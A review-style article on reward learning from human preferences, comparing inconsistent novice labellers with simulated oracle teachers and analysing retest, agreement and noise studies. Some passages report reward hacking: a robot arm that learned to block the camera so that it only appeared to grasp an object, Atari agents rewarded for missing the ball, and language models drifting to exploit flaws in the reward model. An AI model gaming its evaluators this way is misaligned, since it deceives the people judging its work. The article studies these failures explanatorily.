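# Noisy and novice human feedback in reward learning: real people compared with simulated teachers

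## How machines learn rewards from comparisons, and what counts as noise

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number that follows each action, and somebody has to write the function that computes it. The score usually works for a video game, but there is no obvious formula for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. A rough formula tends to leave something out, so the agent collects reward without doing what its designers wanted. In reward learning, people instead watch pairs of behaviours and pick the better one of each pair, a neural network infers a reward function from their choices, and the agent trains on that function. Engineers have used this method on simulated robots, game-playing agents and, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback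 (RLHF), the large language models behind chatbots.

Most experiments on the method involve few people or none. Instead of a human judge, a program answers each comparison using a built-in reward function. Real judges are usually novices, with no training in the task or in machine learning beyond short instructions, and it is far from settled how well results from the program hold for them. Two papers give conflicting evidence. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) reports a study with eight participants in which agents did almost as well on human ratings as on simulated ones. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports that none of the several methods it tested fitted labels from crowd workers well, and that choosing the questions strategically was no better than choosing them at random.

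### The training loop

Most later work follows the procedure below, from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* by Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017). The paper's experiments with robots and Atari games also set the pattern for the field.

1. The agent acts in its environment under its current policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. At the start the policy is random.
2. The software cuts segments out of the recorded behaviour, clips of one to two seconds, and selects pairs of them to show.
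3. A judge watches both segments and picks one, declares a tie, or answers "can't tell". The answer becomes a preference label. A choice puts all the weight on one segment and a tie puts half on each, while the software discards a "can't tell".
4. A neural network, the reward model, adjusts its parameters until the segments that the judge preferred receive higher total scores.
5. The agent trains on those scores as if they were the reward, and its new behaviour supplies new segments.

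The steps run side by side throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues instead collected all the labels at the beginning, the reward model captured only part of the task. In Pong, one agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played the same rally over and over. A judge's answers also shape the later questions, because they change the agent, which produces the clips for the next pairs.

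The best way to select the pairs is less clear. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models at once and asked for comparisons of the pairs on which the models differed most, but this made results worse in some tasks. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, found that this method had no advantage over random selection, so they returned to selecting pairs at random.

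The loop is similar for language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes a version in which a prompt replaces the game situation and two written responses replace the two clips. The reward model is a language model whose last layer outputs a single score. A penalty keeps the trained model close to where it started, because otherwise it may drift towards responses that exploit flaws in the reward model.

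### From choices to a reward function

Fitting a reward model to choices requires an assumption about how choices depend on reward. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and resembles the Elo system for rating chess players. Write R(A) for the sum of the reward model's scores over all the steps of segment A. The probability that a judge prefers A to B is then

P(A over B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))).

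Only the difference between the two totals enters. Adding the same amount to both changes nothing, so labels can never fix the absolute level of a reward, as Liu and colleagues point out. Training then looks for the scores that make the recorded labels most probable, by minimizing the cross-entropy loss

loss = −Σ ( μ(A) · log P(A over B) + μ(B) · log P(B over A) ),

where the sum runs over all labelled pairs and μ is the weight that the label gives to each segment.

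A reward model might currently score the three steps of segment A at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, and those of segment B at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.0. The totals are 1.2 and 0.4, a difference of 0.8, so the predicted probability that a judge prefers A is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.8)), or 0.69. If the judge picks A, the loss for this pair is −log 0.69 = 0.37, and training widens the gap between the scores a little. If the judge picks B, the loss is −log 0.31 = 1.17, and training narrows the gap. The gradient on the scores is proportional to one minus the label's predicted probability, which is 0.31 if the judge picks A and 0.69 if the judge picks B, so the less likely label has more than twice the effect. Wrong labels on easy pairs do so much damage because their predicted probability is low.

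A rationality constant, beta, sets how closely choices follow reward. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark built on simulated judges, multiplies both totals by beta before applying the formula. With the difference of 0.8, a beta of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a beta of 1 gives the 0.69 above, and a beta of 5 gives 0.98. As beta grows without limit, the errors disappear. Multiplying every reward by 5 has the same effect as a beta of 5, so it is impossible to tell from the labels alone whether a judge is careful or the rewards are large. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) uses this scaling to turn random choices into error-free ones.

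In the Bradley-Terry model, errors are most likely when the two segments have nearly equal rewards. When the rewards differ by 5, the judge should be wrong about once in 150 comparisons. But people also press the wrong key on easy comparisons, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that the judge answers at random 10% of the time. Half of those random answers are right by luck, so the predicted error rate never falls below 5%, however obvious the comparison. This assumption is part of the fitted model and doesn't change any labels, although Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, describe it as deliberately switching labels.

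### Why researchers use an oracle

A simulated teacher is any program that answers the comparisons in place of a person. The simplest and most common is the oracle, which adds up the true reward over each segment and always picks the segment with the higher total. The true reward is the function the task's designers wrote, and the learner never sees it.

Money is a smaller part of the case for using an oracle than one might expect. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 human labels took about five hours and cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing in the same run. But the clips come from the agent in training, so every new run needs new labels. Lee and colleagues tested two algorithms against six simulated teachers with ten runs each, or 120 runs per task. People, who take three to five seconds per comparison, could not have kept up. Oracles also make it easier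 to check results through repetition. *Tell me why* (2024) cites statistical significance as the reason for using one, and Metz and colleagues cite scale and reproducibility.

An oracle also lets researchers score an agent, because the oracle's reward function is known. They can measure the agent against that function or, as Ibarz and colleagues did, plot the learned reward against the true one. Researchers can't directly read a person's reward function, as Lee and colleagues note, so they can't compute how well an agent satisfies it. Chat has no programmed reward, but a learned reward model can serve a similar purpose. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), a large reward model trained on real human labels supplies the scores, and a program uses the Bradley-Terry formula to draw simulated choices from them.

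The oracle is an odd model of a person. It judges by everything that enters the reward, including things a person can't see on a screen, which is why Christiano and colleagues removed a penalty on the robots' motor torques from the true reward. It prefers a total of 10.01 to 10.00 as reliably as it prefers 10.01 to zero, and its judgments are unaffected by fatigue. It values a clip by the sum of its rewards, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) acknowledges is a poor match for how people judge. Most importantly, it judges by exactly the standard the designers wrote down.

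*Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) lists three ways real labellers differ from its oracle: they give less direct feedback, label less of the data, and make errors. Its simulations add only the errors. This choice is common and convenient, since a programmer can add errors by flipping labels at random, but it also leaves out the possibility that people want something other than what the oracle rewards.

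### Three things called noise

Researchers use "noise" to mean at least three things: slips, in which a label contradicts the judge's own standard; disagreement between judges; and a difference between a judge's standard and the true reward.

Suppose the task is to make a simulated two-legged robot walk, and the true reward is the distance it covers. In segment A the robot lurches forward 3.0 metres and lands on its knees. In segment B it walks 2.4 metres and stays upright. The oracle picks A because the robot covers more distance.

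Ana also cares about distance, so she prefers A, but she hits the wrong arrow key and the software records a preference for B. If she sees the pair again, she will probably pick A. If she slips once in ten comparisons, the majority of five answers from her will be wrong less than 1% of the time. Ben picks B because he thinks a robot that falls over has not walked, and he will pick it all five times. More labels from him only reinforce the reward model's estimate of a preference he really has. If both judge the pair and Ana hits the right key, each segment gets one vote and nobody has made a mistake. The average, an even split, describes neither of them, and the majority on a larger panel will depend on how many people like Ben the researchers happened to recruit.

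Only Ana's slip is random error, which averages out over repeated comparisons. But her slip and Ben's considered judgement look the same in the stored data, because both are recorded as a label for B where the oracle chose A.

Researchers often don't distinguish among the three. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classes both mistakes and disagreement as label noise, and *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) lists disagreement and subjective judgement among the causes of annotation errors. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) define noise as any departure from a single true preference. They estimated it with a program that flags suspicious labels, and the share flagged ranged from 1.44% in one public dataset to 47.77% in another. A flag shows that a label is hard to predict from the rest, which could be due to a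 mistake, but equally to a minority taste or a weak detector. The higher figure may therefore not be an error rate; if it were, the labels would be almost as unreliable as coin tosses.

In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) checked human labels for a simulated robot hand that manipulates a pen. They found that 60% of the labels in one dataset and 55% in another contradicted the true reward programmed into the task, and they call the labels exceptionally noisy. Random mistakes are unlikely to explain these rates, because a judge who answers entirely at random contradicts the true reward about half the time, and a judge who pays any attention to it does so less often. Unless the excess over 50% is due to chance, something systematically pushed the labels against the true reward. Agents trained on these labels still reached scores of 70 and 89,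 whereas in a separate test with a four-legged robot, performance fell as the share of randomly flipped labels approached 50%. However, Yang and colleagues also trained the agent in the pen task to imitate the stored behaviour, so the good scores are weaker evidence for the labels than they appear.

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) uses "noise" only for lapses of attention, unclear guidelines and plain errors, and treats disagreement that comes from people's beliefs as signal. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several annotators had judged each pair of language-model responses. Annotators' preferences diverged on 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. The researchers sorted samples of the diverging pairs by cause, and over three quarters involved matters such as length, level of detail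 or a prompt open to more than one reading. This is strong evidence against treating all disagreement as error. However, the researchers judged the causes by reading the examples afterwards, and annotators could also have made mistakes on pairs where tastes could differ.

Calling an answer a slip assumes that the person has a standard to slip from. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on survey research to argue that people often answer without holding any view, or make one up on the spot. They accept that disagreement is mostly random error when judges understand the criterion in the same way, hold stable views and use an interface that does not distort their answers. These conditions plausibly hold when people choose between a clearly good and a clearly bad response. They may not hold when people are asked which response is more "helpful",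 because one annotator takes the word to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and another actionable. Each annotator can be consistent, so repeating the question would not reveal that they interpret it differently.

### Scoring people with the oracle's own reward

Experiments that compare people with an oracle usually measure normalized return, which is the true reward an agent earns after training on labels, divided by the true reward an agent earns after training on that reward directly. Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, use a related measure, the correlation between the learned reward and the environment's reward, as a proxy for fit to the labeller's criteria. Both measures are sensible when an oracle supplied the labels, but using them on people's labels means judging people by the oracle's criteria, which may differ from their own.

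If distance and steadiness favour different choices in 30 of every 100 pairs for the walking robot, Ben, who consistently judges by steadiness, contradicts the oracle on those 30. Carl judges only by distance but carelessly reverses his own view on 30 pairs scattered at random, so he also agrees with the oracle 70% of the time. With enough labels, Carl's errors largely cancel, because he still picks the longer distance 70% of the time on any given pair, and his agent can come close to a normalized return of 1. Ben's agent might learn to walk upright at four fifths of the speed, and it would then score 0.8 however many labels he provided. Ben therefore rates as the worse labeller, even though he is the more careful judge. If the designers had rewarded steadiness, the oracle for distance would have rated poorly instead.

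Ibarz and colleagues observe that an agent trained with an oracle can score badly because the reward model fails to fit the labels or because the agent fails to maximize the learned reward. Human labels add two more causes, mislabelling and a gap between the game's score and what the person wants. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, their human annotator penalized dying but the score did not. A low score there reflects some mixture of mislabelling and this gap, and the score alone can't show how much each contributed, which is why they also ran experiments with deliberately wrong labels.

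The bias can also favour people. A human standard that differs from the true reward may happen to guide the agent towards behaviour that earns more of it, and Christiano and colleagues expected that human feedback could sometimes beat training on the true reward itself. The gap between human and oracle scores can therefore understate human error as well as overstate it. For goals that have no programmed reward, such as a backflip, they described the aim in words and asked a person to judge the result. This removes the oracle's advantage of labelling from the same reward used for scoring, but it also rules out comparing people with an oracle, which needs a true reward to produce its labels.

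## Asking the same people the same question twice

The most direct way to tell a mistake from a stable preference is to show a person the same pair again with their first answer hidden. Researchers can seldom run this check on public datasets because, as Ghafouri and colleagues note, the same person rarely rates the same output twice.

### A three-day retest

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports one such check in a study of chatbots that remember personal details about their users. Its 87 participants, crowd workers from the site Prolific, compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Only one answer in each pair drew on the person's stored memories. Participants could rate either answer much better or slightly better, or the two about the same.

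Ten people came back three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs again. They preferred the same answer in 51 cases (68.0%). Agreement was 73.9% (34 of 46) when they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6% (17 of 29) when they had called it slightly better.

If the 75 comparisons were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the overall rate would run from about 57% to 77%, which rules out near-perfect consistency. The sample is too small to establish that strong preferences are steadier than weak ones. The interval is 60% to 84% for "much better" and 41% to 74% for "slightly better", and a gap this large between the two rates would occur by chance about one time in six if strength made no difference. These intervals understate the uncertainty, because ten people supplied all the answers and one erratic participant could move the figures by several points.

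People did not necessarily reverse themselves in the other 32% of cases. None of the 75 original answers was a tie, but participants could answer "about the same" the second time, which counted as a mismatch. Ties made up 18% of the judgments in the main study, so many of the 24 mismatches may be switches to a tie. Estimating an error rate per label from an agreement rate requires further assumptions.

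The low figure is more surprising because the two texts in each pair were not nearly identical. For each participant, a language model had picked the 15 pairs, out of 100, in which the stored memories changed the content most, although two very different answers can still be equally good.

The researchers concluded that "slightly better" labels were too unreliable and tested their reward model only on the 291 pairs with a "much better" label. The model predicted 72.8% of these labels correctly, which they describe as approaching the 73.9% retest rate. A model could exceed that rate, because people's second answers also contain errors. If it always predicted each person's settled view, it could match the first answers more often than the second answers did.

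Agreement was similar for robot clips. In *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback* (de Heuvel, Marta and colleagues, 2025), 31 people judged how a wheeled robot drove past obstacles and a bystander. Each person saw the same 25 pairs of clips three times within about an hour, once in a virtual-reality headset, once in a video from above and once in a video from the bystander's viewpoint, and had to pick one clip from each pair every time. Between any two views, their choices matched 67.0% to 69.2% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choices.

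de Heuvel and colleagues conclude that preferences change with the interface. Some of the changes did follow a pattern, since people who switched tended to favour shorter, straighter paths on the flat screen. But nobody judged the same pair twice in the same view, so the study can't separate the effect of the interface from the inconsistency people would have shown anyway. The two flat-screen views agreed with each other no better than either agreed with the headset, which suggests that ordinary inconsistency accounts for a good part of the changes.

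Some judgments are much steadier. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were, then rated the same pairs again after a substantial delay with the order reversed, and their ratings were highly stable. Similarity is a narrower question than preference, and the order of the responses shouldn't affect it. Still, the result shows that people can repeat a judgment about long texts when they know what they are judging.

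### Does a strong preference predict someone else's answer?

If near-ties cause most of the inconsistency, strong preferences should be easier to reproduce than weak ones. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) tested this across different people, using far more data than the retest. It used HelpSteer3, a public dataset of about 40,000 response pairs, each with votes from several annotators. Annotators chose the better response and rated how much better it was, from 1 (slightly better) to 3 (much better), with no option for a tie. Many of them had to have a relevant degree or work experience, so they were not typical novices.

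The audit held out one annotator's vote at a time. If all the remaining annotators favoured the same response, the researchers averaged the strength of their votes and checked whether the held-out vote pointed the same way. They did this for 7,165 held-out votes:

| Average strength of the other votes | Held-out votes | Same direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
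| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

The gap between the top and bottom groups is 3.65 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 2.98 to 4.32. This result follows almost entirely from how the dataset's creators cleaned it, so it is not firm evidence that strength predicts agreement. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) kept the three votes closest to one another for each pair, and discarded the pair if those three still spanned more than two points.

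If votes for one response count as positive and votes for the other as negative, the mildest possible dissent from two votes of +2 is −1. Those three votes span three points, so the pair is removed. Dissent remains in the data only when two people vote +1 and the third votes −1, or the reverse. The two stronger groups therefore could not show any disagreement, whatever the annotators thought, and the audit could hardly have had a different result. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which applied the same rule to an earlier dataset, gives the example of votes of −3, −1, 2 and 3. The closest three are −1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so the pair is removed even though the annotators contradicted each other. The rule removed 10% of the pairs in that dataset.

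Even the 96.35% overstates agreement. The audit holds out one vote at a time and skips the case if the other two people disagree. When a pair splits two to one, this happens for both majority votes, so a split pair is counted once and a unanimous pair three times. The totals imply that 118 of the 2,467 pairs were split, which is 4.8% of the pairs but only 1.6% of the held-out votes counted.

Agreement looks much lower in data without this filter. Weighted kappa, a common measure of agreement, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and it penalizes large disagreements more heavily. Wang and colleagues report 0.89 for HelpSteer3 after cleaning. Zhang and colleagues found 0.27 in one dataset with four annotators per pair and 0.39 in another, where they inferred preferences from separate ratings of each response. The datasets also differ in their annotators and instructions, so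 the filter doesn't explain the whole difference.

Khorasani and colleagues caution that their rates apply only where the remaining annotators agree, and that the audit can't distinguish a larger difference in quality from a less noisy judgment. The ten-person retest, though small, is therefore more informative about whether the strength of a preference predicts its stability. People in the retest also failed to repeat about a quarter of their "much better" judgments, which is a reason to doubt that near-ties explain all of the inconsistency.

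### Answers without a settled preference

Perhaps some of those people had no settled preference to repeat. Ghafouri and colleagues take this possibility from two lines of research. In a 1964 study of public opinion, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political questions, asked months apart, correlated only weakly. Survey researchers call an answer with no opinion behind it a non-attitude. People give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Psychologists of decision-making found that people often construct a preference when asked for one. They may choose A over B but assign B a higher value, or respond differently to a 90% survival rate and a 10% mortality rate.

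The distinction matters for reward learning because a constructed preference, unlike a non-attitude, carries some information. It reflects considerations the person cares about, although different ones may come to mind next time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if someone picks A over B in 75% of contexts, it can be reasonable to train on that as a weak preference. But they object that a noise model treats this person the same as one who has no view, or one whose answer depends on the wording.

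The researchers looked for pairs of very similar items that the same annotator had scored from 0 to 100, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by 15 points or more. In the PRISM dataset, where people scored chatbot replies, 19.9% of 683 pairs were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, where people scored how harmful a prompt was, 35.7% of 673 pairs were inconsistent. The median annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of their own pairs in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms.

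The two PRISM rates can both be right only if the less consistent half of the annotators supplied fewer than half of the pairs, so many annotators' individual rates may rest on very few pairs. In PluriHarms, four of the seven prompt pairs differed in ways that should change the score, so the three pairs with equivalent meanings are a cleaner test. In those three, 29.2% of the scores differed by more than 15 points and 16.7% by more than 30. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rewording of it.

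Scores can also change without changing the preference label. Someone who scores two responses 80 and 60 one day and 60 and 40 the next has lowered both scores by 20 points but still prefers the first response. The measure therefore shows that people use rating scales inconsistently, but it doesn't show that they reverse their choices.

The researchers then examined 44 cases in PRISM in which someone had given different scores to an identical prompt and reply. They classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. One annotator scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could see as balanced or evasive. We can't tell from these cases how common such changes are, because the researchers selected only cases where the scores differed by at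 least 15 points. The classification is also partly circular, since they counted an unstable answer as a non-attitude when the content seemed to offer nothing to have a preference about.

### Bad annotators or ordinary ones?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that careless people do not produce most of the inconsistency, so removing them would leave much of it in place. Annotators differed in how consistent they were, but the demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural variables tested explained little or none of that variation. They also report that inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks and answered consistently on clear-cut items.

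The robot study offers some support. Across its 31 participants, agreement between each person's answers with the headset and with the view from above had a standard deviation of 9.6 percentage points. With only 25 pairs per person, chance would produce a standard deviation of about 9 points even if everyone were equally consistent. The other two comparisons had standard deviations of 11.8 and 14.2 points, which are consistent with moderate differences between people but not with a clean split into two groups.

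In PluriHarms, filtering out highly inconsistent annotators also flipped the majority's harm classification for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, and Ghafouri and colleagues infer that inconsistency is directional rather than symmetric noise. But the link between consistency and higher ratings may be partly an artefact of the scale, because a person who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers leave open whether filtering out inconsistent annotators would produce a better reward model.

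de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, observed attention more directly. They blurred the text of 1,000 pairs of chatbot responses so that their 300 crowd workers had to move the mouse over words to read them. Three people judged each pair. People often decided without finishing, and skipped more words towards the end of a response, especially in the one they rejected. Yet those who disagreed with each other had read about as much as those who agreed, 57% of the words against 58%.

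People who disagreed read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word versus 315, and were more likely to go back and forth between the two responses. This hesitation fits near-ties or unsettled preferences better than carelessness. The differences are small, though, and the mouse-controlled display may have made people read more deliberately than they would in ordinary paid work.

### When the judge's state changes

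A person may also have a clear preference that depends on their condition at the time. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that sustained stress or exposure to distressing material shifts what annotators reward. They suggest that people under strain may come to favour responses that offer immediate sympathy and unconditional validation.

Their model gives each response a reward that depends on the judge's state as well as on its content. Write p for the probability that a judge prefers A in the usual state, δ for the change in that probability under strain, and f for the share of labels that judges produce under strain. The share of labels for A is then

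p + f · δ.

If strain affects a fifth of the labels and raises the probability of choosing A by 0.15 in those labels, an even split becomes 53% for A. Collecting more labels under the same working conditions only makes the estimate of that 53% more precise. If annotators' states vary independently around their usual state, with no consistent bias toward either answer, the effects cancel like other random noise.

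Judges who work for the same contractor on the same material may also shift together, which makes the average shift harder to measure, though not larger. With groups of 200 people and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 1,000 judges provide only as much information about the average shift as 48 independent ones.

All these numbers are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no data on annotators, and their evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, not from people comparing responses. They present the idea as a hypothesis. Their proposed pilot would measure the emotional style of language models' outputs. They acknowledge that this can't show that annotators' psychological state caused the style.

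Testing the cause requires knowing who gave each label and when, what that person had seen beforehand, and how long they had worked without a break. Public datasets usually lack these records. If the hypothesis is right, preferences should drift with exposure even after controlling for changes in topic, instructions and the models that produced the responses. Randomly assigning annotators to neutral or stressful conditions before they judge the same pairs would give stronger evidence, but inducing stress raises ethical problems. The three-day retest can't identify the cause because it shows only whether people changed their answers.

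### Which causes average out

The evidence points to five causes of variation, and collecting more labels affects them differently.

| Cause | Typical sign | Effect of averaging over more labels |
|---|---|---|
| Inattention | Errors even on easy pairs | Random errors cancel; oversights that judges share remain |
| Near-ties | Changed answers mostly on weak preferences | Errors cancel, and the small difference becomes measurable |
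| Preferences formed on the spot | Answers change with wording or context | Random variation cancels; a pull that affects everyone remains |
| Changing state | Answers drift with workload or exposure | Independent ups and downs cancel; a lasting shift remains |
| Lasting differences between people | Judges repeat themselves but disagree with each other | The differences remain; the result describes the average of the panel |

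Even where errors cancel, averaging recovers the order of two responses more reliably than the size of the gap between them. Suppose attentive judges would pick A 80% of the time, but a fifth of all answers are coin tosses. A's share falls to 74%, so most answers still favor it. But a Bradley-Terry model that doesn't account for the coin tosses gives a reward difference of 1.05 instead of 1.39, and collecting more labels doesn't correct this error.

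Inattention is also less random than a coin toss. If most people skim the end of a long response, most of them will miss the same mistake in its last paragraph, and a larger panel will miss it too. If people have no view at all, their answers will split evenly on average unless something sways them, in which case they will lean towards whatever the wording or layout favours.

Collecting more labels doesn't make people agree when their standards differ, for example because some judge a clip by something other than its summed reward. The annotators in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* were attentive, giving identical responses the top similarity score in 46 of 48 checks, and they were consistent with themselves. Yet their ratings of overall similarity correlated at only 0.47 between annotators.

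## Contractors against an error-free simulated teacher: robots and Atari, 2017

Christiano and colleagues tested whether inconsistent labels make the trained agent worse. Using simulated robots and Atari games, they compared agents trained on people's labels with agents trained on error-free labels from a simulated teacher.

### The design

For most tasks the judges were contractors who had never seen the algorithm. They read one or two sentences about each task. For Swimmer, a snake-like robot, the goal they were given was to move the centre of its body to the right as fast as possible. Before judging an Atari game, contractors had to play it for five minutes, because short clips are hard to follow without knowing the game. They had to choose the clip in which better things happened and ignore anything outside the clips, such as how many lives the player had left. Each answer took three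 to five seconds, and each task took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

The oracle answered instantly and labeled two clips a tie if they had earned the same reward, which was common in games where points are rare. A third set of agents trained directly on the true reward.

| | Robots | Atari |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 8 | 7 |
| Clip length | 1.5 seconds | 1.7 seconds |
| Human comparisons per task | 700 | 5,500 |
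| Oracle labels per task | 350, 700 or 1,400 | Several amounts, including 3,300 and 5,500 |
| Comparisons of a random agent's behaviour at the start | 25% of the total | 500 |
| Runs with human labels | 1 | 1 |
| Runs averaged for each oracle result | 5 | 3 |

### How people compared with the oracle

On the robot tasks, 700 oracle labels were enough to nearly match training on the true reward. Depending on the task, 700 human labels produced about as good an agent as 350 to 700 oracle labels. But on one task, which used a four-legged robot called Ant, the human labels did clearly better than the oracle's.

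On most of the Atari games, human labels did as well as the same number of oracle labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer oracle labels. There were two large exceptions. In Qbert, where the player hops around a pyramid to change the colour of its blocks, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level. In the driving game Enduro, the agent trained on human labels beat even the one trained on the true reward.

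The 40% figure is imprecise because it comes from comparing 5,500 human labels with 3,300 oracle labels, and in several games the extra oracle labels made no difference to the final score. Ibarz and colleagues list approximate scores from the 2017 experiment for six of the games. Agents trained on 3,300 and 5,500 oracle labels scored differently only in Qbert (5,000 against 13,000) and Seaquest (800 against 1,200). In the other four games the two scores were the same, so an agent that matched one also matched the other, and any human deficit could appear only in how fast the agent learned. Converting the 40% into a rate of wrong labels therefore requires further assumptions.

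### When people rewarded progress

The advantage on Enduro came from reward shaping, which means rewarding steps towards a goal as well as the goal itself. The game awards points for passing other cars. An agent that starts by acting at random hardly ever passes one, so it gets almost no signal about what to do. The oracle judged clips by the game's points, so its feedback had the same limitation. Contractors tended to prefer any clip in which the car made progress towards passing, so the reward model could guide the agent before it had passed a car.

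The agent they beat was weak. Christiano and colleagues trained their Atari agents with a version of A3C, an algorithm that learns from many copies of the game running in parallel. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which introduced A3C, reports a score of −82.5 on Enduro after training on the true reward, compared with 475.6 for DQN, an older algorithm that learns to predict the value of each action. When Ibarz and colleagues combined DQN with an oracle, the agent scored 1,400 with 3,400 labels and 1,600 with 6,800, whereas A3C had scored zero with an oracle. Ibarz and colleagues changed other parts of the method too, but the switch to DQN is the most likely reason for the improvement. An oracle's labels evidently contain enough information to learn Enduro, and people's shaping mainly made up for A3C's poor exploration.

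The result on Ant had a different origin. Its true reward included a bonus for staying upright, but the contractors' instructions made standing upright the first priority and speed only a tiebreaker. Christiano and colleagues believe this emphasis helped the robot learn. If so, the people who wrote the instructions deserve at least part of the credit. An oracle programmed with the same rule might have done equally well, but the researchers didn't test one. OpenAI's announcement of the research, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), attributes such cases to people shaping the reward better than whoever wrote the original.

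Oracle labels can shape a reward too. The robots did slightly better with 1,400 of these labels than with the true reward. A label covers a whole clip, so the reward model learns to give some credit to whatever usually comes just before a reward. *learning from human preferences*, an independent reproduction of the method in code, describes a possible example in Pong. After training on simulated labels, the reward model seemed to give a small reward whenever the agent hit the ball, although the game gives points only for winning a rally. The conference version of Christiano and colleagues' paper adds two other explanations for the robots' improvement: a change in the scale of the rewards, and a term in the training that encourages varied actions.

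Shaping can also mislead an agent. In the 2018 experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, people judging Pong and Breakout cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The reward model then sometimes rewarded the agent for missing the ball, because the restart gave it an easy hit. Rewarding progress helps only if the agent can't collect that reward without ever reaching the goal.

### Three explanations for the shortfall

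Christiano and colleagues suggest three reasons why human labels usually did slightly worse on Atari: people made mistakes, contractors labelling the same run were inconsistent with one another, and contractors worked at an uneven pace. They didn't measure how much each contributed.

Besides making slips, people can misread a clip. Christiano and colleagues suspect this explains the failure on Qbert, because 1.7 seconds of the game can be confusing. OpenAI describes a more systematic error in another task. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it. Every evaluator watching from that camera could make the same mistake, but an oracle reading the simulator's state would not. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture so that people could judge depth more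 easily.

Contractors could also be inconsistent because the instructions left room for different standards. The instructions for BeamRider, a shooting game, described hitting enemy ships as good and getting shot as very bad, but didn't specify how to weigh one against the other. One contractor might think destroying two ships made up for getting shot once, while another might not. If they took turns, the reward model would have to fit both standards, and the balance between them would shift depending on who was working.

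The uneven pace can harm training even if every answer is correct, so it is a separate problem from label noise. Christiano and colleagues planned to ask many questions early and fewer later. On Atari, the rate was meant to fall to half its initial value after 5 million training steps and to a tenth after 45 million, out of 50 million in total. An oracle can follow this schedule exactly, but contractors signed up for time slots in a spreadsheet, and the agent went on training whether or not anyone was labelling.

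A full Atari run took about a day, at roughly 2 million steps an hour, and a contractor could label about 1,000 pairs in an hour. The reward model trained on only the latest 3,000 labels, so by a rough calculation, one hour's work could replace a third of its data with clips from about 4% of the run. If nobody then added labels for several hours, the agent could reach situations that the labels didn't cover, where the reward model's predictions would be guesses.

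The Pong agent that kept playing the same rally had trained on error-free oracle labels, all collected at the start of training. In *Learning through human feedback*, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) explain that when feedback stops early, the reward model may overestimate the reward in unfamiliar situations, which the agent then seeks out. This case was extreme, and a moderately uneven pace of labelling may do less damage. The independent reproduction requested labels at a constant rate instead of a declining one, and still trained one agent to play Pong from simulated labels and another to keep level with other cars in Enduro from human labels. On the robot task Hopper, however, Christiano and colleagues attribute the agent's irregular progress to a contractor who departed from the usual labelling schedule.

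The comparison with the oracle therefore changed both who gave the answers and when they gave them. An oracle that answered only when a contractor had been working would have separated these effects. Ibarz and colleagues' later experiments have a similar problem. Their oracle labelled new clips after every round of training, whereas people did so about every six hours, or once in 12 rounds.

The totals may also overstate the number of usable human labels. In the pendulum task, the pendulum was often off the screen, so the instructions warned contractors to expect to answer "can't tell" many times. The software discards those answers, which an oracle never gives, but the 700 comparisons may include them.

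### An allowance for random answers

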